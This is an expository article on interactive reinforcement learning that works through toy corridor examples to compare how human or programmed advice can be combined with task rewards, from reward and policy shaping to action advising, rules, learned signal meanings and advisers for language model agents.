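| The reward | Reward shaping | R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + wĤ(s,a) | Every value the agent learned from the altered reward |
| The values | Q augmentation | Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + wĤ(s,a), for choosing and for learning | A starting estimate, until experience overwrites it |
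| The policy | Policy shaping | π ∝ π_R × π_F | The stored advice, which experience can outweigh |
| The next action | Action biasing | a = argmax [Q(s,a) + wĤ(s,a)], for choosing only | The experience the agent gained by following it |

In the policy shaping rule, π_R is the policy the agent has learned from the task reward, and π_F is the policy based on the advice alone.

The four rules differ most when the advice is wrong. Suppose an agent has the correct values for the corridor, and an adviser then mistakenly praises a step left from cell 2. Ĥ is now 1 for that step and 0 for all others, and w is 1.

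Under reward shaping, the agent collects the predicted praise every time it repeats the step. Moving back and forth between cells 2 and 1 is worth 5.26, compared with 0.9 for walking to the goal, so once the agent discovers the loop, it never reaches the goal. Even in cell 3, one step from the goal, the best plan is to turn back and join the loop. When the advice stops, the agent still has inflated values for all four cells and has to unlearn them.

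Q augmentation counts the praise only once. The agent uses Q′ to choose actions and to calculate updates, and because wĤ stays constant, each update changes Q′ exactly as ordinary Q-learning would. The advice therefore acts as an initial estimate. With a learning rate of 0.5, the agent steps left from cell 2 four times, lowering its estimate for that action each time, and then walks to the goal. Advice that wrongly rates a good action as bad can do more lasting harm, because an agent that never tries the action cannot raise its estimate.

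The designer also has to keep the added term permanently. If the advice had correctly favoured the step right, Q for that step would settle at −0.1, the true 0.9 minus the 1 that the advice supplies. If the designer then removed the term, the agent would go left.

Action biasing changes only how the agent chooses actions, so a Q-learning agent's values stay correct even while it follows bad advice. The agent turns left in cell 2 as long as w is above 0.171, the gap between the true values of the two moves. If w shrinks by 2% per episode, the agent keeps turning left for 88 episodes, all of which end at a time limit, and then walks to the goal.

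Policy shaping keeps the advice as a separate set of probabilities, so the harm from bad advice depends on how reliable the agent assumes the adviser is. COACH also changes the policy, but it uses praise to update the policy's parameters directly, so the agent can no longer separate the effect of the praise from what it has learned by trial and error.

### An extra reward that leaves the best policy alone

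The reward is the riskiest of the four places, but one kind of extra reward is safe there. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let the designer give each state a number Φ(s), its potential. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof takes a few lines. Over a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted extra rewards add up to

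[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each intermediate term, such as γΦ(s₁) or γ²Φ(s₂), appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so after T moves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode ends in a state with potential zero, or continues forever with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by this same amount, so the best policy does not change.

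In the corridor, let Φ be the cell number, except at the goal, where Φ is 0. The four steps of the direct walk bring extra rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and −3. After discounting, these add up to 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.567 − 2.187 = 0. An agent that moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1 gets 0.9 for each step right and −1 for each step left. The step left comes one move later, so its −1 is discounted to −0.9, which cancels the gain. Since the extra rewards total 0 for both walking and looping, the choice between them depends only on the task reward.

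It is easy to forget to set the potential to zero at the goal. With Φ = 4 there, the agent would gain 2.62 from shaping over the walk, which does no harm in a corridor with one exit. But in a task with several endings, the agent might choose the ending with the highest potential instead of the one with the highest reward.

The theorem guarantees that the extra rewards don't change which policy is best, but not how fast the agent finds it. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with action values based on the potential. A bad potential therefore has the same effect as bad initial action values, much like wrong advice under Q augmentation.

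The ideal first guess is the state value under the best policy. With those values as the potential, the task reward and the extra reward for each move add up to that move's advantage under the best policy, which is 0 for every step right and a small penalty for every step left. An adviser who judged every move by this advantage would give the agent the task reward plus perfect shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any extra reward that is not potential-based can make a worse policy come out best. They traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to this. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) emphasise in *Calculus on MDPs* that potential-based rewards are safe whatever the transition probabilities. More changes are harmless if they only need to be safe for one particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises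 all of them. In the corridor, for example, praise of +1 for every step right is harmless while w is below about 0.27. But the designer must already know the task to find that limit, which drops to 0.02 at γ = 0.99.

The original proof assumes that the potential never changes. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the result to work by Porteus in 1975 and credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending it to potentials that vary over time. The terms still cancel if, on leaving a state, the agent subtracts the same potential it added on entering. An adviser's feedback also shifts during training, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) treats the conditions under which guarantees survive such changes as a separate question.

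### Why praise does not fit the formula

If an adviser gives +1 for every step right, the formula fixes the potentials of cells 3, 2, 1 and 0, working back from the goal, at −1, −1.9, −2.71 and −3.44. These potentials determine the advice for every other move. The adviser would have to give −0.71 for a step left from cell 3, −0.54 from cell 2 and −0.39 from cell 1, and +0.34 for walking into the wall in cell 0. The 0.71 penalty in cell 3 is also the point at which turning back from that cell stops being worthwhile.

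People don't give feedback like this. Most praise more than they criticise, so their criticism could hardly cancel their praise. The formula also requires the same reaction to any two actions that lead from one state to the same next state, even if the adviser likes only one of them.

A designer can convert praise into the required form, but this loses most of its content. Knox and Stone (2010) tried it by setting Φ(s) to the highest predicted reaction in each state. For the adviser who praises every step to the right, Φ is 1 in all four cells. Steps left and right between these cells therefore earn the same extra reward, which doesn't help the agent learn which way to go. This method had the least effect of the methods tested in their experiment. Knox and Stone concluded that praise contains information mostly about which actions are better within a state and little about which states are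 better. They added that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use the second kind of information.

Defining potentials over state-action pairs avoids this loss. Wiewiora and colleagues called their version look-ahead advice, and researchers have also built potentials from demonstrations. Knox and Stone (2012) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* that look-ahead advice with Ĥ as the potential is equivalent to Q augmentation when states and actions are finite and the agent uses a common action-selection rule such as ε-greedy or softmax.

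### Eight ways to combine praise with a task reward

In 2010, Knox and Stone compared eight methods, including the forced potential, on mountain car, where the task reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. They took two finished models of human praise, one from a middling trainer and one from the best of 19 trainers. Each new agent learned from the task reward for 500 episodes with the help of one of these models. The agents learned with SARSA(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next.

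One method not yet described is control sharing. With probability w the agent takes the action that Ĥ rates highest, and otherwise it chooses for itself. Judged by total reward over the 500 episodes, the methods did as follows:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Action biasing | Best with both models |
| Control sharing | Second best |
| Reward shaping, with a fading weight | Better than SARSA(λ) alone |
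| Q augmentation | Better than SARSA(λ) alone |
| Initial Q values copied from Ĥ | Small gain at most |
| Potential from the highest Ĥ | Little effect |
| Ĥ's preferred action as an extra action | Good with the best model, bad with the middling one |
| Ĥ as an extra input feature | Worse than SARSA(λ) alone |

In a table of values like the corridor's, Q augmentation and copied initial values would be nearly equivalent. These agents instead used an approximation with tuned settings, and Knox and Stone suspect that the methods that changed the agent's initial model did badly because the settings no longer suited the changed model.

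The best initial values also depended on whether the agent had advice. SARSA(λ) alone did best when all values started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. Each action the agent takes turns out worse than its estimate, so it tries everything. With advice, this optimism works against the adviser, because the estimates for the recommended actions fall as the agent follows them, and the actions the adviser rejected begin to look better. Almost every combination of SARSA(λ) with advice did better when the values started near −120, roughly the score of a good policy. Even with twice as many episodes, SARSA(λ) alone did worse than most of the methods that had beaten it.

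In 2012 Knox and Stone tested the four best methods again, adding a second task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Action biasing and control sharing again beat both SARSA(λ) and the trained TAMER agent, in total reward and in final performance. Reward shaping made no significant difference on the new task, even at its best weight. The two leading methods also did better across the range of weights, which matters because a designer usually cannot try many weights and keep the best. Knox and Stone concluded that advice helps more when it affects the choice of action more directly and alters the learning update less. Reward shaping is meant to guide exploration, but it does so only by changing what the agent learns.

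This conclusion rests on two small tasks and on three models of human praise, one of them trained by an author. All three came from competent trainers, so the experiments provide little evidence about bad advice.

In both sets of tests, the person had finished training before the agent began to learn from the task reward. A single fading weight is too crude when the adviser steps in halfway, because the advice may be fresh in one part of the task and absent in another. Knox and Stone therefore made w depend on the agent's current situation. The agent keeps a trace for each feature of the situation, which rises when the adviser trains the agent where that feature is active and decays otherwise. The weight w is proportional to the average trace over the active features. In their illustration, this average is 0.9 near a recently trained state and 0.05 far from it. Action biasing and control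 sharing also outperformed SARSA(λ) in this setting, but the differences were not statistically significant, with three runs per condition, all trained by one of the authors.

### Labels as evidence about the right action

All these methods use a weight that the designer has to choose. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues replaced it with the adviser's consistency C, the probability that a label is correct. Their algorithm, Advise, allows for wrong labels using a rule that follows from Bayes' theorem.

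Suppose the adviser has labelled an action "right" p times and "wrong" n times. If the action really is right, labels like these have probability Cᵖ(1 − C)ⁿ. If it is wrong, they have probability (1 − C)ᵖCⁿ. When both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the action is right is

Cᵖ(1 − C)ⁿ / [Cᵖ(1 − C)ⁿ + (1 − C)ᵖCⁿ]

Dividing top and bottom by Cⁿ(1 − C)ⁿ leaves only the difference Δ = p − n:

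C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For Δ = 2, this gives 0.94 if C is 0.8 but only 0.69 if C is 0.6. The result is the same whether the adviser gave two labels or twenty, as long as "right" is ahead by two.

Griffith and colleagues also assumed in their experiments that each state has exactly one right action, so praise for one action is evidence against the others. The probability π_F of an action is then proportional to C^Δ × (1 − C)^S, where Δ is that action's own value and S is the sum of the other actions' Δ.

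The agent's own policy π_R comes from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single number. The agent repeatedly samples a value for each action and counts how often each action has the highest value. It then multiplies the two policies and rescales the result so the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the agent's early experience in cell 2 gives left a probability of 60% and right 40%, and the adviser has twice labelled moving right as correct. At C = 0.8, the two labels give odds of 16 to 1 for right, and the agent moves right with probability 0.91. At C = 0.6, the odds are only 2.25 to 1, and the probability is 0.60. Experience can also outweigh wrong labels. If the adviser has mistakenly approved left twice at C = 0.8, an agent that is 99% sure from experience that right is correct still moves right with probability 0.86, and that probability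 rises as the agent becomes more certain.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man (a 5-by-5 grid) and Frogger (a 4-by-4 grid), with a simulated adviser that knew the best action in every state. They varied how often the adviser gave a label and how often the label was correct. The scores below are the gain in total reward over learning without advice, as a fraction of the highest possible total, averaged over 500 runs of 300 episodes. The first number is for Pac-Man and the second for Frogger.

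| Method | Always labels, always correct | Labels 10% of actions, always correct | Always labels, 55% correct | Labels 50% of actions, 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.16 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.14 / 0.03 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.17 / 0.05 |

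Advise won six of the eight comparisons and never did noticeably worse than learning without advice. Control sharing, one of the two best methods in Knox and Stone's tests, did worst here. It hands over control regardless of how accurate the labels are, which works with a competent trainer but fails badly when 45% of the labels are wrong. Reward shaping caused the familiar loops. In Frogger, Griffith and colleagues had to cut its feedback reward to 1 to prevent them, and in Pac-Man the agent moved back and forth between two cells until the ghost came near.

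The comparison favours Advise somewhat, because it was given the true C, while the other methods kept settings that Griffith and colleagues had tuned for perfect advice. They respond that they could not have worked out those settings from C. When they varied the strength of the feedback in action biasing, large values worked well with labels that were 80% correct. With labels that were 55% correct in Pac-Man, the best strength was zero, which means ignoring the adviser. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 labelled states, the three rival methods had almost no effect, because their influence faded before the agent had learned the game. Advise still helped, since C does not depend on the size of the task.

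Advise, like TAMER, is safe from loops because the agent never adds up Δ over future steps. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting labels turns them into values. That is true in the sense that Δ is a number attached to each action in each state.

Counting labels state by state also fails in tasks with too many states to visit each one twice. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the counts with a neural network that predicts which actions are right. In simulation, this method on average matched or beat the methods it was compared with.

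### Guessing the adviser's consistency wrongly

With a real person, the agent has to guess C. Griffith and colleagues tested guesses of 0.55, 0.8 and 1.0 for an adviser whose true consistency was 0.8 and who labelled half of the actions. At 0.55, the agent learned hardly faster than without advice, because the formula then gives seven agreeing labels only as much weight as one label has at 0.8. At 0.5, labels have no effect, and below 0.5 the agent treats praise as criticism.

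A guess of 1.0 for C was too high, but it still made learning faster in both games. Griffith and colleagues caution that an overestimate can also leave the agent with a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. At 1.0, a single "right" label gives every other action a probability of zero. That probability stays zero when multiplied by whatever the agent has learned for itself, so only another label can correct a wrong one. The adviser in their experiments gave labels often enough to correct such mistakes. Griffith and colleagues recommend guessing slightly too high when the exact value is unknown, and leave estimating C during training to future work.

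Setting C to the adviser's true overall consistency does not protect the agent from an adviser who makes the same mistake every time. Griffith and colleagues assume that the adviser knows the correct action and that errors occur at random on the way to the agent, so correct labels eventually outnumber wrong ones in every state. Suppose instead that the adviser is correct in four cells out of five but believes the agent should go left in cell 2, when it should go right. Overall consistency is still about 0.8, but each new label for cell 2 multiplies the odds in favour of left by four. After ten labels the odds are about a million to one, and the agent needs equally strong evidence from its own experience to go right.

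## Suggested actions, rules and instructions in language

Instead of labeling an action after the agent takes it, a person can suggest one beforehand. The agent still takes the action itself, or refuses if the designer allows it, and the reward shows whether the suggestion was good. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a suggestion conveys more information than a label, since naming one of eight actions conveys three bits and "correct" or "incorrect" conveys one.

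In the simplest design, a suggestion only determines the agent's next action. An adviser who says "right" at every step gets an untrained agent through the corridor to the goal in 4 moves, compared with an average of 20 if it wandered. But with Q-learning, this walk changes only the estimate for moving right in cell 3. If the adviser then leaves, the agent still wanders through cells 0 to 2. It learns from a suggestion only when the move leads to a reward or to a state it already values. The timing of suggestions therefore matters a lot, especially if the adviser can make only a few.

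### Advising on a budget

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied advisers that could make only a fixed number of suggestions. Both the adviser and the agent were programs, and the adviser had already mastered the task. It could observe the agent's states and actions but not its value estimates. To measure how much a state matters, the adviser took the gap between the best and the worst action by its own values:

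I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

In the corridor, this importance rises from 0.07 in cell 0 to 0.19 in cell 3. With a threshold of 0.16, the adviser would save its suggestions for cells 2 and 3. Torrey and Taylor compared four ways to spend the budget:

| Rule | The adviser makes a suggestion when |
|---|---|
| Early advising | It has any suggestions left |
| Importance advising | I(s) reaches a threshold |
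| Mistake correcting | I(s) reaches a threshold and the agent has announced a wrong action |
| Predictive advising | I(s) reaches a threshold and the adviser predicts a wrong action |

In Pac-Man, the adviser could make 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of moves in one well-played game, over a training run of 1,000 games. When adviser and agent used the same algorithm and the same description of the game, mistake correcting outperformed importance advising, which was slightly ahead of early advising. For agents with the better of two descriptions, early advising made no significant difference. Predictive advising came close to mistake correcting because the adviser guessed the agent's next move correctly about 80% of the time. In mountain car, the adviser guessed correctly only about half the time, and predictive advising no longer outperformed importance advising.

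The evidence for correcting mistakes is stronger than that for waiting for important states. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of adviser and agent and reported the best one, whereas early advising had no threshold to tune. A small lead over early advising could come partly from this tuning.

Agents could also overtake their advisers. In one experiment, the adviser used a poor description of the game, with which agents level off at about 2,600 points, and the agent used a better one, which allows about 3,800. Mistake correcting and predictive advising still helped the agent, and it eventually outscored its adviser. It could do so because it learns from the reward that follows a suggestion and does not have to copy the adviser. Low initial value estimates helped, as in Knox and Stone's experiments.

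Early advising works better when the agent uses a deep neural network and the advice budget is small, according to *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Such an agent computes its learning targets from its own unreliable estimates, and early experience that contains rewards makes those targets more stable. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) found that the best Pac-Man players were not always the best advisers, and that how much a player's scores varied relative to their average also mattered.

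### Agents that ask for help

All four rules require the adviser to watch the agent until the budget runs out, which is a lot to ask of a person. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, let the agent decide when to call for attention. They tried three triggers:

- The gap between the agent's own highest and lowest action values is large, so the state seems important.
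- The gap is small, so the agent seems uncertain.
- The state is unlike any the agent has visited, so it is unfamiliar.

These triggers depend on estimates that may be poor. If a new agent's estimates are all zero, the gap is zero everywhere, so the agent would never ask for advice under the importance rule and would always ask under the uncertainty rule. Amir and colleagues' agents had usually practised Pac-Man for 100 games before the advice began.

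Agents that relied only on asking for advice scored lower than agents whose adviser watched constantly and corrected important mistakes. After 200 games, the constantly watched agents averaged 3,056 points, while the next best method reached 2,688. But their adviser had to look at about 72,400 game states, compared with at most about 6,400 for any method in which the agent asked.

Amir and colleagues then combined the two. The agent alerted the adviser when it estimated that a state was important, and the adviser suggested an action only if the state was in fact important and the agent's intended move was wrong. Agents scored as well as they did when the adviser watched constantly, and the adviser looked at 11% fewer states, although advising lasted 50 games longer. The reduction was larger when the agents had practised for 300 games, because their estimates of importance had improved.

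Asking when uncertain worked worse in this combination than asking at random. Two actions often have similar values because the choice between them hardly matters. In the corridor, the gap between action values is smallest in cell 0, where a wrong step does the least harm. Amir and colleagues expect uncertainty and unfamiliarity to be more useful as reasons to ask in tasks such as mapping new territory, where the agent can undo almost any mistake.

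The most striking benefit of advice was for agents that had trained in a version of the game without power pellets, which let Pac-Man eat the ghosts. In the full game, these agents did not learn to use the pellets on their own, but they improved quickly with advice. The adviser was again a program, so "attention" in this study is a count of game states and does not include the tiredness or distraction of a person who has to keep checking the game.

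### How long to keep a suggestion

The agent can store an adviser's suggestions and reuse them, or learn to imitate them, as in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, so that the adviser does not have to repeat them each time the agent returns to the same state. But if a stored suggestion is wrong, the agent can repeat the mistake. Bignold and colleagues point to a method in which the agent applies each suggestion to similar states and relies on it less over time, unless the adviser renews it.

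Suppose the corridor agent has stored the mistaken suggestion "left" for cell 2 and otherwise always moves right. If it always obeyed the suggestion, it would never reach the goal. If it obeys with probability 0.8, each wrong step adds two moves, and an episode takes 12 moves on average instead of 4. If this probability shrinks by 5% per episode, it is 0.29 after 20 episodes, and the mistake adds less than one move on average. The agent also becomes less likely to obey good suggestions at the same rate, but this does little harm if it has learned the value of the suggested move by then.

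### Rules written in advance

A rule suggests an action and specifies when to take it. RATLE, Maclin and Shavlik's Q-learning agent, took advice in this form. In a video game example reproduced in lecture slides from Kansas State University (2000), the agent should move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. The advice language also had loops, such as pushing an obstacle east and following it while there is room.

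RATLE stores action values in a neural network and turns each rule into new units of that network. A unit can represent "enemy near to the west and obstacle near to the north" if each condition has a weight of 4 and the unit has a threshold of 6. With the usual sigmoid activation, its output is 0.88 when both conditions hold and 0.12 when only one does. A positive connection from this unit to the value of "move east" makes that move more attractive when both conditions hold. Q-learning then adjusts these weights along with all the others, so experience can override the rule.

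Suppose somebody tells the corridor agent "in any cell, move left", and the agent stores this as a single weight of 1, which it uses as the value of moving left in all four cells. The agent already has the correct values for moving right. In cell 0, the value of moving left is 1 and the value of moving right is 0.729, so the agent moves left and hits the wall. It gets no reward and stays in a cell whose best value is 1, so the update target is 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight falls to 0.95. Each further attempt lowers it by another 5%. After the seventh attempt, the weight is 0.698, which is less than the value of moving right in any cell, so the agent walks to the goal.

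Because the cells share a weight, seven mistakes in cell 0 were enough to correct the rule everywhere. If the rule were wrong only in cell 0, this sharing would do harm, since the agent would also rely less on the rule in cells where it was right.

Later researchers stated rules as constraints on the action values. Najar and Chetouani give the form "if condition then Q(s,a) ≥ 1". The agent looks for values that fit both its experience and the constraint, and it pays a penalty for departing from either. Suppose the constraint says that moving left from cell 2 is worth at least 1, while experience keeps returning the true value, 0.729. If the penalty grows in proportion to the error, with a weight of 1 for each observation and w for the advice, the total is

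n × |Q − 0.729| + w × max(0, 1 − Q)

where n is the number of observations. With w at 10, the lowest total is at Q = 1 for up to nine observations and at Q = 0.729 from the eleventh onwards. The weight therefore sets how much contrary experience it takes to overrule the adviser.

Few people could say how much future reward an action will bring, so *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, by Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues, lets the adviser say only that one action is better than another in certain states. In simulated soccer, for instance, a player with an opponent close by and an open teammate should prefer passing. This example comes from *Rule Extraction for Transfer Learning*, in which a program extracts the rules from what an agent learned in another task. Such rules are only approximately right for the new task, so the agent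 must be able to refine or ignore them.

An absolute ban prevents this, because the agent never tries the action. If a designer enforces "never move right from cell 2", the corridor agent can never reach the goal.

### Are people better at suggesting or at judging?

Most of these experiments used programs as advisers. Bignold and colleagues studied how people behave when they can suggest actions, compared with when they give evaluative feedback. They recruited 20 university students with no experience of machine learning and explained mountain car to them, including the best way to solve it. Ten students pressed a key to agree or disagree with the car's last action, which added 1 to the reward or subtracted 1 from it. The other ten told the car to accelerate left or right, and the car always did so. All participants had half a second per step, which they could adjust, and could stop whenever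 they liked.

The people who suggested actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps as those who judged the car's actions, and their advice was almost twice as accurate. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the judgements were right at most a little more than half the time, about as often as random key presses would be, even though the people making them knew the solution. The most likely explanation, which Bignold and colleagues also favour, is that the advice arrived late. The best direction usually stays the same for several steps, so a late "left" is usually still correct. But an untrained car changes its action almost at random, so a late "disagree" often applies to an action the person would have approved of.

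The result therefore partly reflects the software. The experiment attached each verdict to the car's latest action, without the correction for reaction time that TAMER uses. The participants had also learned a simple rule, to accelerate in the direction of travel, which they could apply without watching what the car chose. People would have no such rule in a task that they can judge but not solve.

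The evidence that people were more willing to make suggestions is weaker. The difference in the number of steps is significant by the usual standard (p = 0.037), but the difference in the share of steps is not (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues call the second difference significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, exactly the p-value for their finding that people who made suggestions felt the agent followed their advice better. Those who gave verdicts showed the familiar preference for praise. Overall, 66% of their verdicts were positive, and every person's share was at least 57%.

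### Choosing among several advisers

An agent with several advisers has to decide which to follow. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, report that agents overwhelmingly prefer "conservative" advisers that offer low rewards. The study was a simulation without people, and the advisers were five programs that had learned to reach the same corner of a 10-by-10 grid. Each had a different reward for arriving (from 5 to 100) and a different penalty per step (from 0.01 to 1). A new agent then followed the adviser with the highest total reward so far. Over 1,250 runs, it chose the adviser with the goal reward of 5 in 93% of interactions and the one with the goal reward of 100 in 1.5%.

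Mesto and Cruz attribute the agent's preference to the step penalties. Early in training the agent mostly fails, so an adviser with small penalties builds up a better total. But by this explanation, the agent should have preferred another of the five advisers, which had a smaller penalty than the favourite (0.01 against 0.05) and a larger goal reward (10 against 5). The advisers also differed in more than their rewards, since they had trained from different starting cells and with different amounts of exploration.

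The favourite's advice was also no more cautious, since all five reward schemes make a shortest path to the goal the best policy. The selection rule is a more likely cause, because a running total favours whichever adviser the agent has already followed most. If following one adviser has earned 5 points on each of three occasions, and following another has earned 9 points on a single occasion, the rule picks the first because its total is 15. The experiment is therefore better evidence about this rule than about any aversion to risk in learning agents.

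In a second experiment, the goal moved every ten episodes, and the agent consulted the adviser that specialised in the current goal. An agent without advice reached the goal in 18% of episodes, and one with a perfect, always available adviser reached it in 85%. Mesto and Cruz found that advice was useful only if the adviser was available at least 60% of the time and correct at least 60% of the time.

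These thresholds depend on how bad the wrong advice is. In this simulation, when the adviser was wrong, it always named the worst action, and the agent always obeyed. If such an adviser is right 40% of the time, a corridor agent needs 41 moves on average to reach the goal, twice as many as it needs when wandering. If the adviser's errors were random moves, the agent would need only 8. Human errors probably fall in between, so 60% accuracy is probably not a general requirement.

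### Signals that nobody has defined

In the methods described so far, the agent starts with the meaning of instructions such as "right". Usually a programmer has linked each word or gesture to an action beforehand, which forces every adviser to use the same signals. Najar and Chetouani describe several ways for an agent to learn the meanings itself.

Grizou and colleagues built a robot that inferred the task and the meaning of spoken signals together. It had a list of possible tasks and could compute the right behaviour for each. The idea is that signals make consistent sense only under the correct task. Suppose an agent knows that its goal is cell 2 or cell 4, and its adviser uses "ba" and "du" for good and bad, in an unknown order. Over several attempts it observes the following:

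| Move | Word | If the goal is cell 2 | If the goal is cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 1 | ba | Correct | Correct |
| Right from cell 3 | du | Wrong | Correct |
| Left from cell 3 | ba | Correct | Wrong |

If the goal is cell 2, "ba" always follows a correct move and "du" a wrong one. If it is cell 4, neither word has a consistent meaning. Assuming the adviser picks the wrong word 10% of the time and the agent had no preference beforehand, the odds after three signals are about eight to one for cell 2, so the agent has learned both its goal and the meanings of the two words.

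Grizou and colleagues used the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating the task from the current guess about the signals' meanings and estimating the meanings from the current guess about the task. They later applied the approach to good and bad signals in recordings of brain activity. The approach needs a list of candidate tasks that includes the true one, and with some lists the agent cannot tell which task is true. If the goal were either cell 0 or cell 4, every move towards one would be a move away from the other, so both goals would explain the signals equally well, with the meanings of "ba" and "du" swapped, however many signals the agent collected.

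An agent can also learn meanings from reward, without a list of tasks. Branavan and colleagues used a policy-gradient method to interpret written instructions for a computer program, such as "click start, point to search". The agent tries an interpretation of the text, carries out the resulting commands and receives a reward based on the outcome. Interpretations that lead to success become more probable, much as successful moves do under REINFORCE. Branavan and colleagues later extended the method to instructions that give a goal but not the steps. To fill in the steps, the agent also learns how the program responds to commands.

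The agent can even use what it knows about some states to interpret a signal and then apply the meaning elsewhere. One method that Najar and Chetouani describe averages the agent's policy over the states in which it has received signal i:

Pr(a|i) = Σ Pr(a|s) × Pr(s|i)

Suppose the corridor agent has heard a whistle equally often in cells 1, 2 and 3, where it now moves right with probabilities 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. By this formula, the whistle means "right" with probability 0.7. If the agent then hears the whistle in cell 0, where it has learned nothing yet, it has a reason to move right. If its policy were mistaken, it would misinterpret the whistle, so it has to keep revising its interpretation as it learns.

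### Written advice for language models

Large language models can act on written advice without first learning what the words mean. Recent research has turned to training them from advice and criticism, often from another model. *ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains the adviser and leaves the agent unchanged, which is useful when customers can use a company's model but cannot alter it. The adviser is Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and the agents are versions of Gemini and Claude. Before each of the agent's responses, the adviser either writes advice or stays silent, and no person gives advice at any stage.

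The adviser learns partly from reward. It makes several attempts at each task, and the algorithm makes it more likely to repeat advice from attempts that scored above the average. The scores show which attempts went well but not which piece of advice was responsible, so another model reviews the imperfect attempts and proposes corrections to particular pieces of advice. A copy of the adviser receives these corrections, and the original learns to match the copy's word probabilities without receiving them.

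Sensible advice can fail to improve an agent's performance. Agrawal and colleagues describe an agent that finds flights reliably but guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. Advice to look up the number fixes the error, while more detailed advice about searching for flights changes nothing. Yet learning from the redundant advice still alters the adviser, and may weaken its good advice in other situations.

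They analyse this in a simplified model where the adviser chooses between a better and a worse piece of advice. The adviser's log-odds of giving the better advice settle at the average of the log-odds that the corrections recommend. Suppose useful corrections favour the better advice by 80 to 20, and redundant ones favour neither. If half of the corrections are redundant, the adviser eventually gives the better advice 67% of the time. If only a fifth are redundant, the figure is 75%.

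ADVISD tries to filter out the redundant corrections. It calculates how probable the agent's recorded response is under the adviser's own model, with and without the original advice. If the two probabilities are close, the advice probably had little influence, and the algorithm drops the correction. It keeps corrections for moments when the adviser should have spoken but stayed silent, since there is no original advice to test.

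On BFCL-v3, a test of how well models use software tools, agents with this adviser scored 4.2 to 6.4 percentage points higher than agents whose adviser had learned from reward alone. On a second test, EnvScaler, the gain was 3.9 to 5.1 points. Keeping the same number of corrections at random, instead of using the filter, lowered scores by 2.5 to 4.9 points. An adviser trained with Gemini also helped Claude, and one trained with Claude helped Gemini.

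Related methods use written criticism to train the agent itself. Agrawal and colleagues cite SDPO (2026), in which a copy of the agent is shown either feedback from the environment or a successful attempt, and then guides the original. ADVISD trains its adviser in a similar way. Earlier systems such as Reflexion (2023) only gave the agent feedback to use in its next attempt, without changing its weights. Changing the weights lets the agent keep what it has learned once the criticism is gone, but it also keeps the effects of mistaken criticism until further training corrects them. ADVISD's filter does not prevent this, because it estimates how much the original advice influenced the agent and does not check whether the correction is right.

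## Demonstrations as a starting point for trial and error

Unlike a suggestion, a demonstration covers the whole task. In the corridor, a single recording contains four steps to the right and the reward at the end, so an agent that has it doesn't need to wander until it finds cell 4. How much the agent gains depends on how the algorithm interprets the recording.

### Actions to copy or a goal to pursue

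Behaviour cloning treats a demonstration as a list of correct answers. The learner trains on pairs of states and actions until it can predict what the demonstrator would do in each state. It needs no reward and no trial and error. After one demonstration in the corridor, it has learned to move right in cells 0 to 3.

Inverse reinforcement learning treats a demonstration as evidence of what the demonstrator wanted. The algorithm searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is close to optimal, and the agent then learns from that reward by trial and error. If the demonstrated route is blocked, an agent that has inferred the goal can look for another, whereas a behavioural clone can only copy the demonstrated actions.

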